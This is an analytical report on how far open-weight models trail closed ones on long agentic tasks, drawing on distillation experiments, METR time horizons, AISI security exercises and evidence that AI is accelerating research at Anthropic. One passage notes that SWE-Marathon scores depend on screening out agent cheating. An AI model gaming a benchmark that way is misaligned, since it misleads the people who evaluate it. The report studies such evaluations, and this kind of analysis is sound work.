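A full attempt can take about 12 hours, which was too long for reinforcement learning, so the team stopped attempts after two hours at first, then after four, and finally after six. A model from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss family scored whatever the agent had produced by then, and every piece of the attempt received the same score. Most attempts reached the limit at the same time, which overloaded the grader and left the other machines idle, so the team started the next round of attempts during grading.

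| Stage | PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| After general fine-tuning | 38.6 |
| After imitating Claude's trajectories | 55.9 |
| After reinforcement learning with a 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
| With a 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| With a 6-hour limit | 62.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the teacher | 69.8 |

KLong closed 77% of the gap to its teacher. It also beat Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which is about ten times its size and scored 51.3. But K2 Thinking is a general model, and the team designed KLong's training around this kind of task.

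Imitating Claude accounts for 72% of KLong's improvement and reinforcement learning for the other 28%. Much of what the model learned from Claude may have been to keep working for longer. Before imitation, it worked for 1.5 hours and 115 turns on average, and afterwards for 8.9 hours and 733 turns. The experiment can't separate the benefit of working longer from that of working better. It also doesn't show that longer time limits caused the later gains, because the models with longer limits had also been trained more.

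The skill may not transfer far. Reinforcement learning raised the number of solved tasks from 304 to 314 of 500 on SWE-bench Verified, from 7 to 8 of 48 on a hard command-line benchmark, and from 15 to 23 of 300 on a security benchmark. Gains this small could be due to chance.

The team was small but had a large computing system, which could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once and had over 25,000 disk images. A university group without such a system could copy the method only on a smaller scale.

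### What imitation can and can't teach

A trajectory from a stronger model shows how to order the work, when to run a test and how to recover from an error. It also shows that a long task is worth continuing.

But providers of closed models often return only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it. In the billing job, Claude might open the discount module right after repairing the date function because its reasoning suggests that two faults cancel each other out. A student model trained on Claude's actions without that reasoning may learn to open the discount module after every date repair, even when there is no reason to.

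The teacher's output also omits the probabilities it assigned to each option. At one step, a teacher might give a 50% chance to running the tests and 30% to reading another file, but the output shows only the option it picked. A developer would have to sample that step about 100 times to estimate the 50% to within about five percentage points, and a trajectory has thousands of such choices.

Lacking the teacher's weights is most limiting in on-policy distillation, which requires the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote. A developer can compute these for any model whose weights it has, but closed services generally don't provide them. Moonshot used on-policy distillation to merge nine of its own models, but a developer can't normally use Claude or GPT as a teacher.

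The student can therefore learn only from the teacher's own runs. Even if it made an unfamiliar move only once in a thousand turns, it would leave the teacher's path in 52% of runs at KLong's average length of 733 turns, so it also needs reinforcement learning. A closed model could grade the student's attempts, but someone would still have to build the tasks and run the attempts.

### The dispute over distillation

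In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of breaching its terms of service by training on Claude's output. It counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed about 150,000 to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic said that Moonshot and MiniMax had focused on areas such as coding and tool use, while DeepSeek's requests included asking Claude to grade answers against rubrics.

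The three companies didn't immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment. Anthropic didn't publish the exchanges, so outsiders can't check who was behind them or how many were used to train a model. Anthropic acknowledges that companies routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, and it objects only to competitors distilling its models without permission.

Nobody has measured well how much distillation has contributed to the catch-up. Anthropic argued that the three companies' advances depend in significant part on abilities taken from American models, but it did not estimate the share. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, replied, also without an estimate, that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much for a whole model, though the other two companies' totals were more substantial.

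How much a developer gains depends on how good its model already is and how well the examples match the tasks, so the number of exchanges alone doesn't show the gain. If each exchange was one call in an agent's trajectory, and a trajectory took 117 calls, as in the *daVinci-Agency* data, then Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would make about 29,000 trajectories and DeepSeek's 150,000 about 1,300. KLong improved greatly with thousands of Claude's trajectories, but GLM-4.6 got worse when researchers trained it on 66,000.

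These two experiments give very different estimates of imitation's share of the improvement. In KLong, which started from a fairly weak model, imitation produced 72% of the improvement on one benchmark. For GLM-4.6, its contribution was negative. Neither result establishes the share for a model like K3, which went through far more reinforcement learning. Moonshot built all nine of K3's final teachers itself, but that doesn't establish where the examples for the earlier fine-tuning came from. A developer could measure the share by training the same model at full scale with and without a closed model's output, and publishing both results.

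### What is available to another developer

The table lists the main ingredients of a long-running agent and how easily a new developer could get them in late 2026.

| Ingredient | Availability | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Training algorithms | Public | GRPO and on-policy distillation, with formulas and many settings |
| A strong base model | Public | DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, subject to their licences |
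| Sandbox software | Public | AgentENV |
| Short coding tasks | Public | Tens of thousands of single repairs |
| Large-scale sandboxes and chips | Rebuildable at a cost | Up to 2,048 sandbox hours per update with NVIDIA's settings |
| Long tasks with reliable verifiers | Rebuildable at a cost | KLong generated its tasks from published papers |
| Expert problems and rubrics | Rebuildable at a cost | Zhipu used outside companies |
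| A closed model's answers and actions | For sale, with restrictions | Anthropic's terms don't allow rivals to train on them |
| A closed model's full reasoning and probabilities | Mostly withheld | Needed to use it as a teacher in on-policy distillation |
| Closed companies' environments, user data and failed experiments | Withheld | Other developers have to find substitutes |
| Kimi K3's training data and in-house tests | Withheld | Moonshot released the weights without them |

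## How many months behind are open-weight models on long tasks?

On long tasks, most measurements since mid-2026 show the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. Other tests and ways of counting give gaps of under two months to ten months. A developer can buy, copy or rebuild most of what it needs to match the best closed agents, but this takes time.

### How to compute a lag

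An open-weight model's lag on a test is the time between its release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as well.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with further post-training, scored 337. The first closed model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026.

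By 3 December the same calculation gave 93 days, although neither model had changed. The first figure is how far behind the model was when it became available to download. The second is the current age of the best downloadable level of ability, which grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

The lag also depends on which release date is used. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model was available through Moonshot's paid service from 23 October, which gives a lag of 52 days instead of 64. The 52-day figure is a better measure of how long Moonshot needed to catch up, while the 64-day figure matters more to someone who wants to run the model on their own machines.

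The lag grows between releases and drops with each one, so its average over time is higher than its value at release. If a new model appears every R days and is always L days behind at release, the average lag is L + R/2. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July, and K3.1 Pro's weights followed 100 days later. If nobody had released a better open-weight model in between, the lag would have climbed to 194 days before dropping to 64. It may have climbed less, because other developers released strong models in those months, including Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, lists among the models that K3.1 Pro overtook.

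All these figures cover only levels of performance that open-weight models have already reached. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with a score of 368, which no open-weight model had matched. Nobody can calculate the lag for that score until one does, so current estimates can't yet show whether open-weight developers are finding the latest advances unusually hard to match.

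### Lags on general indices

Most estimates of the lag come from indices that combine many tests. Raschka finds that several leading open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind at release. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. In December 2026, Ergo was the best American open-weight model and was about three months behind K3.1 Pro.

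Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had been four months, or 8 points, behind on average since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, or about 7 points.

A small change in score can change a lag by months, because closed models advance in jumps. In Epoch AI's table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That is between GPT-5, which scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 that November. Counting from Gemini 3 Pro, K2.6 was five months behind. If it had scored 1.6 points lower, GPT-5 would have matched it, and the lag would have been more than eight months. The interval for K2.6's score, 148.4 to 159.3, is easily wide enough for such an error, though some of the uncertainty probably affects all models alike.

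The lag also depends on how it is measured. Instead of counting from the first closed model above K2.6, one could draw a straight line between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and count from the date it crosses 151.6. That is late September 2025, which makes the lag nearly seven months.

Even two indices from the same company can give different starting points for measuring the lag. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro scored 55 at launch, while Fable 5.1 scored 53. Willison reports that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. On this index, the lag would therefore have to be counted from Opus 5.5's release.

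*Archi* (2026) describes agents that do a single practical job, answering questions about running the CMS experiment, a particle detector at CERN. The best open-weight model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, matched GPT-5.3, which had come out about four months earlier, but did slightly worse than GPT-5.5.

General indices mix long tasks with short questions in mathematics, science and programming. A model could catch up on the short questions first, so we also need tests with known task lengths.

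### The time horizons of open-weight models

METR's time horizon is the most direct measure of task length, but METR has measured few open-weight models. The table uses horizons from METR's original task suite, as listed in Wikipedia's *METR*. Each lag is the number of calendar months between the open-weight model and the first closed model in that list with an equal or longer horizon.

| Open-weight model | Release | 50% horizon | Lag at 50% | 80% horizon | Lag at 80% |
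|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 min | 6 months | 4 min | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 32 min | 5 months | 4 min | 8 months |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 45 min | 6 months | 7 min | 6 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 58 min | 7 months | 12 min | 9 months |

METR reached a similar conclusion about DeepSeek's mid-2025 models, whose autonomous abilities it found comparable to those of the best models from late 2024.

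The lag for Kimi K2 Thinking is counted from OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a horizon of 56 minutes, just short of K2 Thinking's 58. Treating the two horizons as equal, which is reasonable given METR's wide confidence intervals, would make the lag nine months.

A ratio of horizons avoids this problem. If the horizon of closed models doubles every D months, then:

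lag = D · log₂(H_closed / H_open)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings between the two horizons, and D is the time per doubling. When K2 Thinking came out, GPT-5 had the longest horizon of any closed model, at 138 minutes. This is 2.4 times K2 Thinking's 58 minutes, or 1.25 doublings. On METR's original suite, the horizon doubled every 165 days, about 5.4 months, so the formula gives a lag of 6.8 months, close to the seven months from the direct count.

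Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and reported a lag of about 4.4 months in September 2026. With its doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, this corresponds to a horizon ratio of 1.74:

5.5 × log₂(1.74) = 5.5 × 0.80 = 4.4 months

METR's more recent doubling times are shorter. The same ratio then represents less time:

| Doubling time of closed models | Lag at a ratio of 1.74 |
|---|---|
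| 5.5 months (Mozilla's fit) | 4.4 months |
| 4.3 months (METR, January 2026) | 3.4 months |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 2.9 months |

If closed models are improving faster than Mozilla assumed, and they can still handle tasks only 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can, then open-weight models are less than 4.4 months behind. If the 4.4-month lag is right, the ratio must be larger. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that lag means closed agents can handle tasks 2.3 times as long. The lag helps predict when an ability will become downloadable, while the ratio is more useful for choosing a model for a particular job today.

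Neither number has much support from measurements of recent open-weight models. K2 Thinking is the last open-weight model added in METR's list of updates, which runs to May 2026. The blogger louismegatron points out that the results for the revised suite include no Chinese models. Mozilla calls its own calculation a simplified reproduction.

Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag also fits poorly with METR's last open-weight result, a horizon of 58 minutes for K2 Thinking. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. If an open-weight model matched that 4.4 months later, in June, the open-weight horizon must have grown from 58 minutes to 12 hours in a little over seven months. That is one doubling every two months, roughly twice as fast as Mozilla's estimate of one every 3.9 months for open-weight models. K2 Thinking's figure comes from METR's older task suite, but the revised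 suite changed most models' horizons by far less than twelvefold. A lag of 4.4 months in task length is therefore possible but looks optimistic.

### A 20-hour exercise

Better evidence about 2026 models comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In one of its tests, a security exercise in a simulated company network, an agent has to complete 32 steps in sequence. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. An agent gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. AISI counts the completed steps, so the results can show how far an agent got even when it didn't finish.

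AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares this exercise with 70 shorter security tasks. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 came out in June:

| Open-weight model | Lag on short tasks | Lag on the 20-hour exercise |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | More than 7 months |

GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, but it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on the long exercise. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and wasn't among the best closed models for this kind of work.

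Both models were further behind on the long exercise than on short tasks in the same subject. This suggests that open-weight developers find long-task ability harder to reproduce than the individual skills. AISI considers the evidence from the long exercises weaker because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether an agent that stalled lacked a skill needed for the next step or had trouble planning and persisting. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, so a single difficult step could account for much of the difference.

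If GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks, its 50% horizon would be about five hours. That would be much longer than K2 Thinking's 58 minutes, but shorter than Mozilla's estimate implies.

Kimi K3 did better a month later. AISI tested it with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole exercise once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it six and seven times. K3 could therefore complete a 20-hour exercise, as the closed models could, but far less reliably.

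By December, AISI needed harder exercises, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results on three new ones. Claude Mythos 5 came out in June, K3.1 Pro in October, and K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lag is four or five months, depending on which K3.1 Pro release is counted. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July. In 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

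The finding that K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5 is based on few successes. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the easiest of the three exercises in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. K3.1 Pro completed a harder version once, and Mythos 5 came close. With only ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 60% would still succeed three times or fewer about 5% of the time, so the two models' true success rates could differ a lot.

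Neither model completed the hardest exercise, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did. No open-weight model has matched that level of ability yet, so the lag is still growing. AISI uses Mythos 5 to represent the best that closed models could do in June, but by December Anthropic had a more capable model.

Epoch AI's estimate for the same field is at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on 16 October that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on its index of security tests, performed about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. K3.1 Pro appeared a week later. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months outside security work, on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture. Its general index showed a lag of four months in May.

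### Moonshot's own result on SWE-Marathon

One long test seems to show no lag. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 succeeded in 42% of its attempts on SWE-Marathon, the set of programming projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, compared with 35% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was then one of the two strongest closed models and had come out only about five weeks before K3.

The difference may be due to chance. If Moonshot made five attempts at each of the 20 tasks, as the benchmark's creators did, K3 had seven more successes in 100 attempts than Fable 5. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about seven successes. The uncertainty is larger than that because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

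A developer that tests its own model also makes many choices that can favor that model. It can pick the scaffold, the time limit and the number of tokens, and it chooses which results to publish. It also knows its own model better than a rival's. On SWE-Marathon, results also depend on how strictly the developer screens out cheating.

In its launch post, Moonshot acknowledged that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) found that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. On FrontierSWE, another programming benchmark, K3 scored 81.2 and Fable 5 scored 86.6, according to Mozilla.

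The Decoder reports in *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* that Artificial Analysis's own tests largely confirmed Moonshot's results. But K3 averaged 17 steps on AISI's exercise, against 28.5 for the best closed models, which doesn't fit with a lead on long tasks in general.

The SWE-Marathon result is good evidence that K3 can finish some very long programming projects when its developer sets up the test, but it is weak evidence about how K3 compares with Fable 5. An outside tester could settle the question by running both models in the same scaffold with the same limits. The tester wouldn't need Moonshot's permission, because K3's weights are public.

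CAISI tested the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified in its own setup, where it solved 56.2% of the tasks, compared with 63.0% for GPT-5 and 66.7% for Claude Opus 4. K2 Thinking therefore still trailed Opus 4, which was released more than five months earlier. This gives only a minimum for the lag, and the tasks are short repairs, but the comparison between the models is fair.

### Public and private tests

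Open-weight models look closer to closed ones on public tests, which anyone can download, than on private ones. An analysis of 17 benchmarks from 2026 found a lag of roughly four to six months on nine public tests and eight to ten months on eight private ones.

The analysis set a series of thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, it measured the time from when the first closed model passed it to when the first open-weight model did. This produced about 110 measurements. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

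The simplest explanation is that developers of open-weight models train more on public tests or on tasks very similar to them. This may happen by accident, if test questions end up in the training data, or because a developer repeatedly adjusts its model to do well on a well-known benchmark. If this explanation is right, the figure from private tests is the better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work.

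Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often avoid the Chinese developer's own service and use another company that hosts the model. METR, for example, requires a host that keeps no data, and it ran K2 Thinking through Novita AI. Subtle faults in a host's setup would lower an open-weight model's score, while closed models run on their developers' own servers. Subject matter may also contribute to the lag on private tests, because all the benchmarks that the analysis classed as reasoning tests were private.

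The gap between closed and open-weight models also depends on how much guidance the agents get. *NIBench* (2026) tested 11 closed and eight open-weight models on 56 brain-scan analysis tasks, with and without a protocol explaining the method. With the protocol, the best closed model scored 0.994 and the best open-weight model scored 0.845. Without it, the best scores were 0.949 and 0.658. The gap almost doubled, from 0.149 to 0.291, when the agents had to work out the method themselves.

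This resembles the difference between a well-specified benchmark task and a vague request at work, so the lag in everyday use may be longer than the lag measured on benchmarks. But the open-weight models in *NIBench* ran on local machines, and the one that did best with the protocol had 122 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for K3, so a test with K3 might have shown a much smaller gap.

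### Unreleased closed models

Every lag so far is measured from a closed model's release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. A measure of how long it takes to reproduce an ability should start when a company first had it.

For o3, part of the difference is the nearly four months between OpenAI's first published results and the model's release, which Epoch AI's table dates to 20 December 2024 and 16 April 2025. K2 Thinking's lag of about seven months on METR's tasks is measured from o3's release. Measured from December, it would be more than ten months, if the December version already had the same horizon.

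The same correction applies to open-weight developers, which also finish models before they publish them. Moonshot ran K3.1 Pro as a service for 12 days before it released the weights, and it must have had a working version before that. The net correction depends on which side waits longer, and outsiders rarely know that.

### Cost per task

Comparing models at equal cost often favours open-weight ones. AISI gave every model the same budget of 100 million tokens. At the developers' list prices, an attempt that used the full budget cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A user could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus.

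louismegatron uses METR's older data to argue that two attempts with a Chinese open-weight model can match one with a leading closed model at a lower cost. If an agent succeeds with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts, so its two attempts would match one attempt by a model that succeeds half the time.

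For long tasks this argument has two problems. Attempts at the same task aren't independent, because an agent fails some tasks however often it tries, as GPT-5 did on some of METR's tasks. The user also has to recognise which attempt succeeded, which is easy if a program can check the result. For other work, an expert might need hours to compare two finished projects.

The best open-weight models' price advantage has also narrowed. *키미 K3.1 프로* (송, 2026), an article on the Korean news site Wikitree, reports that K3.1 Pro costs $2.11 per task on Artificial Analysis's tests. Opus 5.5 costs 2.8 times as much (about $5.90), but it is faster and gives shorter answers. K3.1 Pro costs the same per token as GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed OpenAI model.

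### Reliability

The 80% horizon is the relevant measure for someone who needs an agent to succeed four times out of five. The lag was three months longer at 80% than at 50% for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and two months longer for Kimi K2 Thinking. It was the same for gpt-oss-120b and shorter for DeepSeek-V3. The 80% horizons are only a few minutes long and rounded to the nearest minute, so these differences could easily come from rounding or from a handful of tasks. METR's data therefore don't show that open-weight models generally lag further behind at the higher success rate.

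K3's results on AISI's 20-hour exercise suggest a lag in reliability, since it finished once in ten attempts while the best closed models finished at least six times. But K3.1 Pro succeeded slightly more often than Mythos 5 on the new exercises. Any lag may be temporary, with a new model barely able to complete a task and its successor completing it more often.

### Estimates of the lag

The estimates below are for different models, tests and dates, so an average of them would have no clear meaning. "At release" means when the open-weight model was released.

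| Lag | Date of estimate | Test and method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | October 2025 | General index, average (Epoch AI) |
| 4 months | May 2026 | General index, average since January (Epoch AI) |
| Roughly 2–6 months | December 2026 | General index, several leading models at release (Raschka) |
| 64 days | 4 November 2026 | General index, K3.1 Pro when its weights came out (Raschka) |
| 93 days | 3 December 2026 | The same model and index, 29 days later (Raschka) |
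| 4–6 months | 2026 | Nine public benchmarks, time between first models to pass each threshold |
| 8–10 months | 2026 | Eight private benchmarks, same method |
| 5–7 months | December 2024 to November 2025 | METR's 50% horizons, four models at release (Wikipedia) |
| 4.4 months | September 2026 | Trends fitted to METR's data (Mozilla) |
| 2.9 months | November 2026 | Mozilla's horizon ratio with METR's newer doubling time |
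| 6–10 months | 2025 | Security tests, models released from January to September (AISI) |
| 4–5 months | July 2026 | Short security tasks, two models (AISI) |
| Just under 7 months | July 2026 | 20-hour exercise, GLM-5.2 (AISI) |
| 6–7 months | October 2026 | Index of security tests, GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI) |
| 4–5 months | December 2026 | New long exercises, K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 (AISI) |

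## Will the lag shrink or grow?

The answer depends on which published growth rate is used for closed models. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that the length of task agents can handle was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight agents would catch up in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. But METR's latest doubling time for closed models is 3.6 months, and at that rate open-weight agents would fall further behind.

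### How much depends on the growth rates

In Mozilla's estimate, closed agents can handle tasks 1.74 times as long, which is a gap of 0.8 doublings. The gap closes at the difference between the two growth rates, so the time to parity is

T = 0.8 / (1/D_open − 1/D_closed)

where each D is a doubling time in months. With Mozilla's figures, open-weight models gain 0.256 doublings a month and closed models 0.182, so the gap shrinks by about 0.075 a month. The table keeps the open-weight rate at 3.9 months and changes only the closed one.

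| Doubling time of closed models | Closed-to-open ratio after a year | Time to parity |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months (Mozilla) | 0.94 | 11 months |
| 4.9 months (slow end of METR's November interval) | 1.13 | 15 months |
| 4.3 months (METR, January) | 1.43 | Almost 3 years |
| 3.6 months (METR, November) | 2.08 | Never |
| 2.1 months (fast end of METR's November interval) | 10.8 | Never |

The interval that Kinniment and colleagues give for closed models therefore allows for either parity in 15 months or an elevenfold gap after 12 months.

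Updating only one of the two rates isn't quite fair, because METR's November figure includes newer closed models and tasks of up to 200 hours, and nobody has published a matching figure for open-weight models. If open-weight developers follow at a fixed distance, their progress will speed up too, only later. For example, if they are always 4.4 months behind and the doubling time for closed models suddenly drops from 5.5 months to 3.6, open-weight models will continue at the slower rate for the next 4.4 months. During that time, the ratio of closed to open-weight time horizons will rise from 1.74 to 2.3, and then it will stop rising. Anyone who fitted trends during those months would conclude that open-weight models were falling behind for good, even though the lag in months had not changed.

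Growth rates also go out of date quickly. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, which was already somewhat above the long-run trend. A month later, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Planned Obsolescence called its own forecast much too conservative.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January revision, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' computing power. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that fiftyfold by reallocating what it has, but a company already using 50% can only double it before having to buy more chips. METR's November measurements show no such slowdown yet. If one comes, it will probably reach closed companies first, giving open-weight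 developers a chance to catch up.

### The forecast for 3 December 2026

In mid-2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) calculated the open-weight lag for each month on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the monthly values reached zero on 3 December 2026, a date that has already arrived.

Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, didn't take the date seriously. The same calculation on 18 separate benchmarks gave an average lag that had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but it had grown moderately on most of the other benchmarks.

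Open-weight models had not caught up by 3 December. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) put three closed models at the top of the index on 18 November, the third with a score of 61. Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55 at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which came out around the end of September. On this index, the lag was therefore about a month when K3.1 Pro appeared and a little over two months on 3 December.

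The straight-line forecast was wrong about parity but roughly right that the lag on this index would become short. It predicted the lag on long tasks poorly, which was still four to seven months on most measurements. A developer that learns from released models also needs time to train and test its own, so its lag should level off before it reaches zero, which a straight line cannot show.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues against drawing a single trend line. It splits the history of language models into three eras and uses different benchmarks for each, because a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they have mastered it. In each era, a company with closed models jumps ahead with a new method, and other developers then work out what it did.

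| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that caught up | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

The 17 months count from the release of GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. That pattern fits Opus 4.5 better than GPT-5.2, and three eras are very little evidence, especially when the analysts choose the models and benchmarks afterwards. The cycle seems more useful than the halving. If it is right, the lag will grow again whenever a closed company finds something new, however short it was the month before.

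### Faster research inside closed companies

Agents that speed up AI research could produce such a jump. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen staff interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use.

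METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

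When METR included models from all developers, the factor was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." If Anthropic is right, its secrecy slows competitors. But any company would rather keep its research data private, so the redactions are weak evidence of how much the data would help.

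Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a private version put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. In a separate review of that document, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

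If overall progress doubled in speed, that would imply a much larger effect on individual researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress comes from computing power and better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, so that output grows with the square root of each, a threefold speed-up with the same computing power needs nine times as much work. Cotra's range is four to nine times, raised to about ten because ideas get harder to find.

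Informal polls of Anthropic's staff included estimates as high as twelve, but METR gave them little weight. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this makes researchers more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

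Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind, although agents were automating some parts of it. Decrypt reported in October that DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But Koray Kavukcuoglu of DeepMind said in an interview, which The News International covered on 29 November, that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

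Both assessments can be right because they concern different companies. The case for a large acceleration is strong only for Anthropic, and the best evidence for it is not public.

### What a speed-up would do to the lag

Suppose closed models start improving a times as fast, while open-weight developers continue at their old pace from L months behind. For the first L months the lag doesn't change, because open-weight models are still working through progress from before the speed-up. After that, t months from the start, it is

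lag = t − (t − L)/a

If the lag started at five months in October 2025, then by November 2026, 13 months later, it should have grown to 8.8 months with Anthropic's factor of 1.9, or to 7.3 months with the all-developer factor of 1.4. Most measurements on long tasks since mid-2026 are below both figures. The most recent, for K3.1 Pro on security exercises, is four to five months.

Open-weight developers have therefore probably sped up as well. They can use agents too, and an early version of Kimi K3 did much of Moonshot's low-level code optimisation. Alternatively, the acceleration may not have fully reached the models on sale. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's public models alone can be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate. The acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included.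 If that is the explanation, the lag will grow once Anthropic releases those internal models.

### Models, weights and data that companies keep back

If closed companies hold finished models back for longer, lags measured from release will look shorter even if open-weight developers get no faster. Cloutier and colleagues give two examples of such delays. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Claude Mythos finished in mid-February 2026, Anthropic waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5, a model of the same class.

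Partial releases make even a model's release date uncertain. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google at first offered that model only to selected users. Other developers can't train on a model's output until they have access to it, so a longer wait for access may also slow their catch-up.

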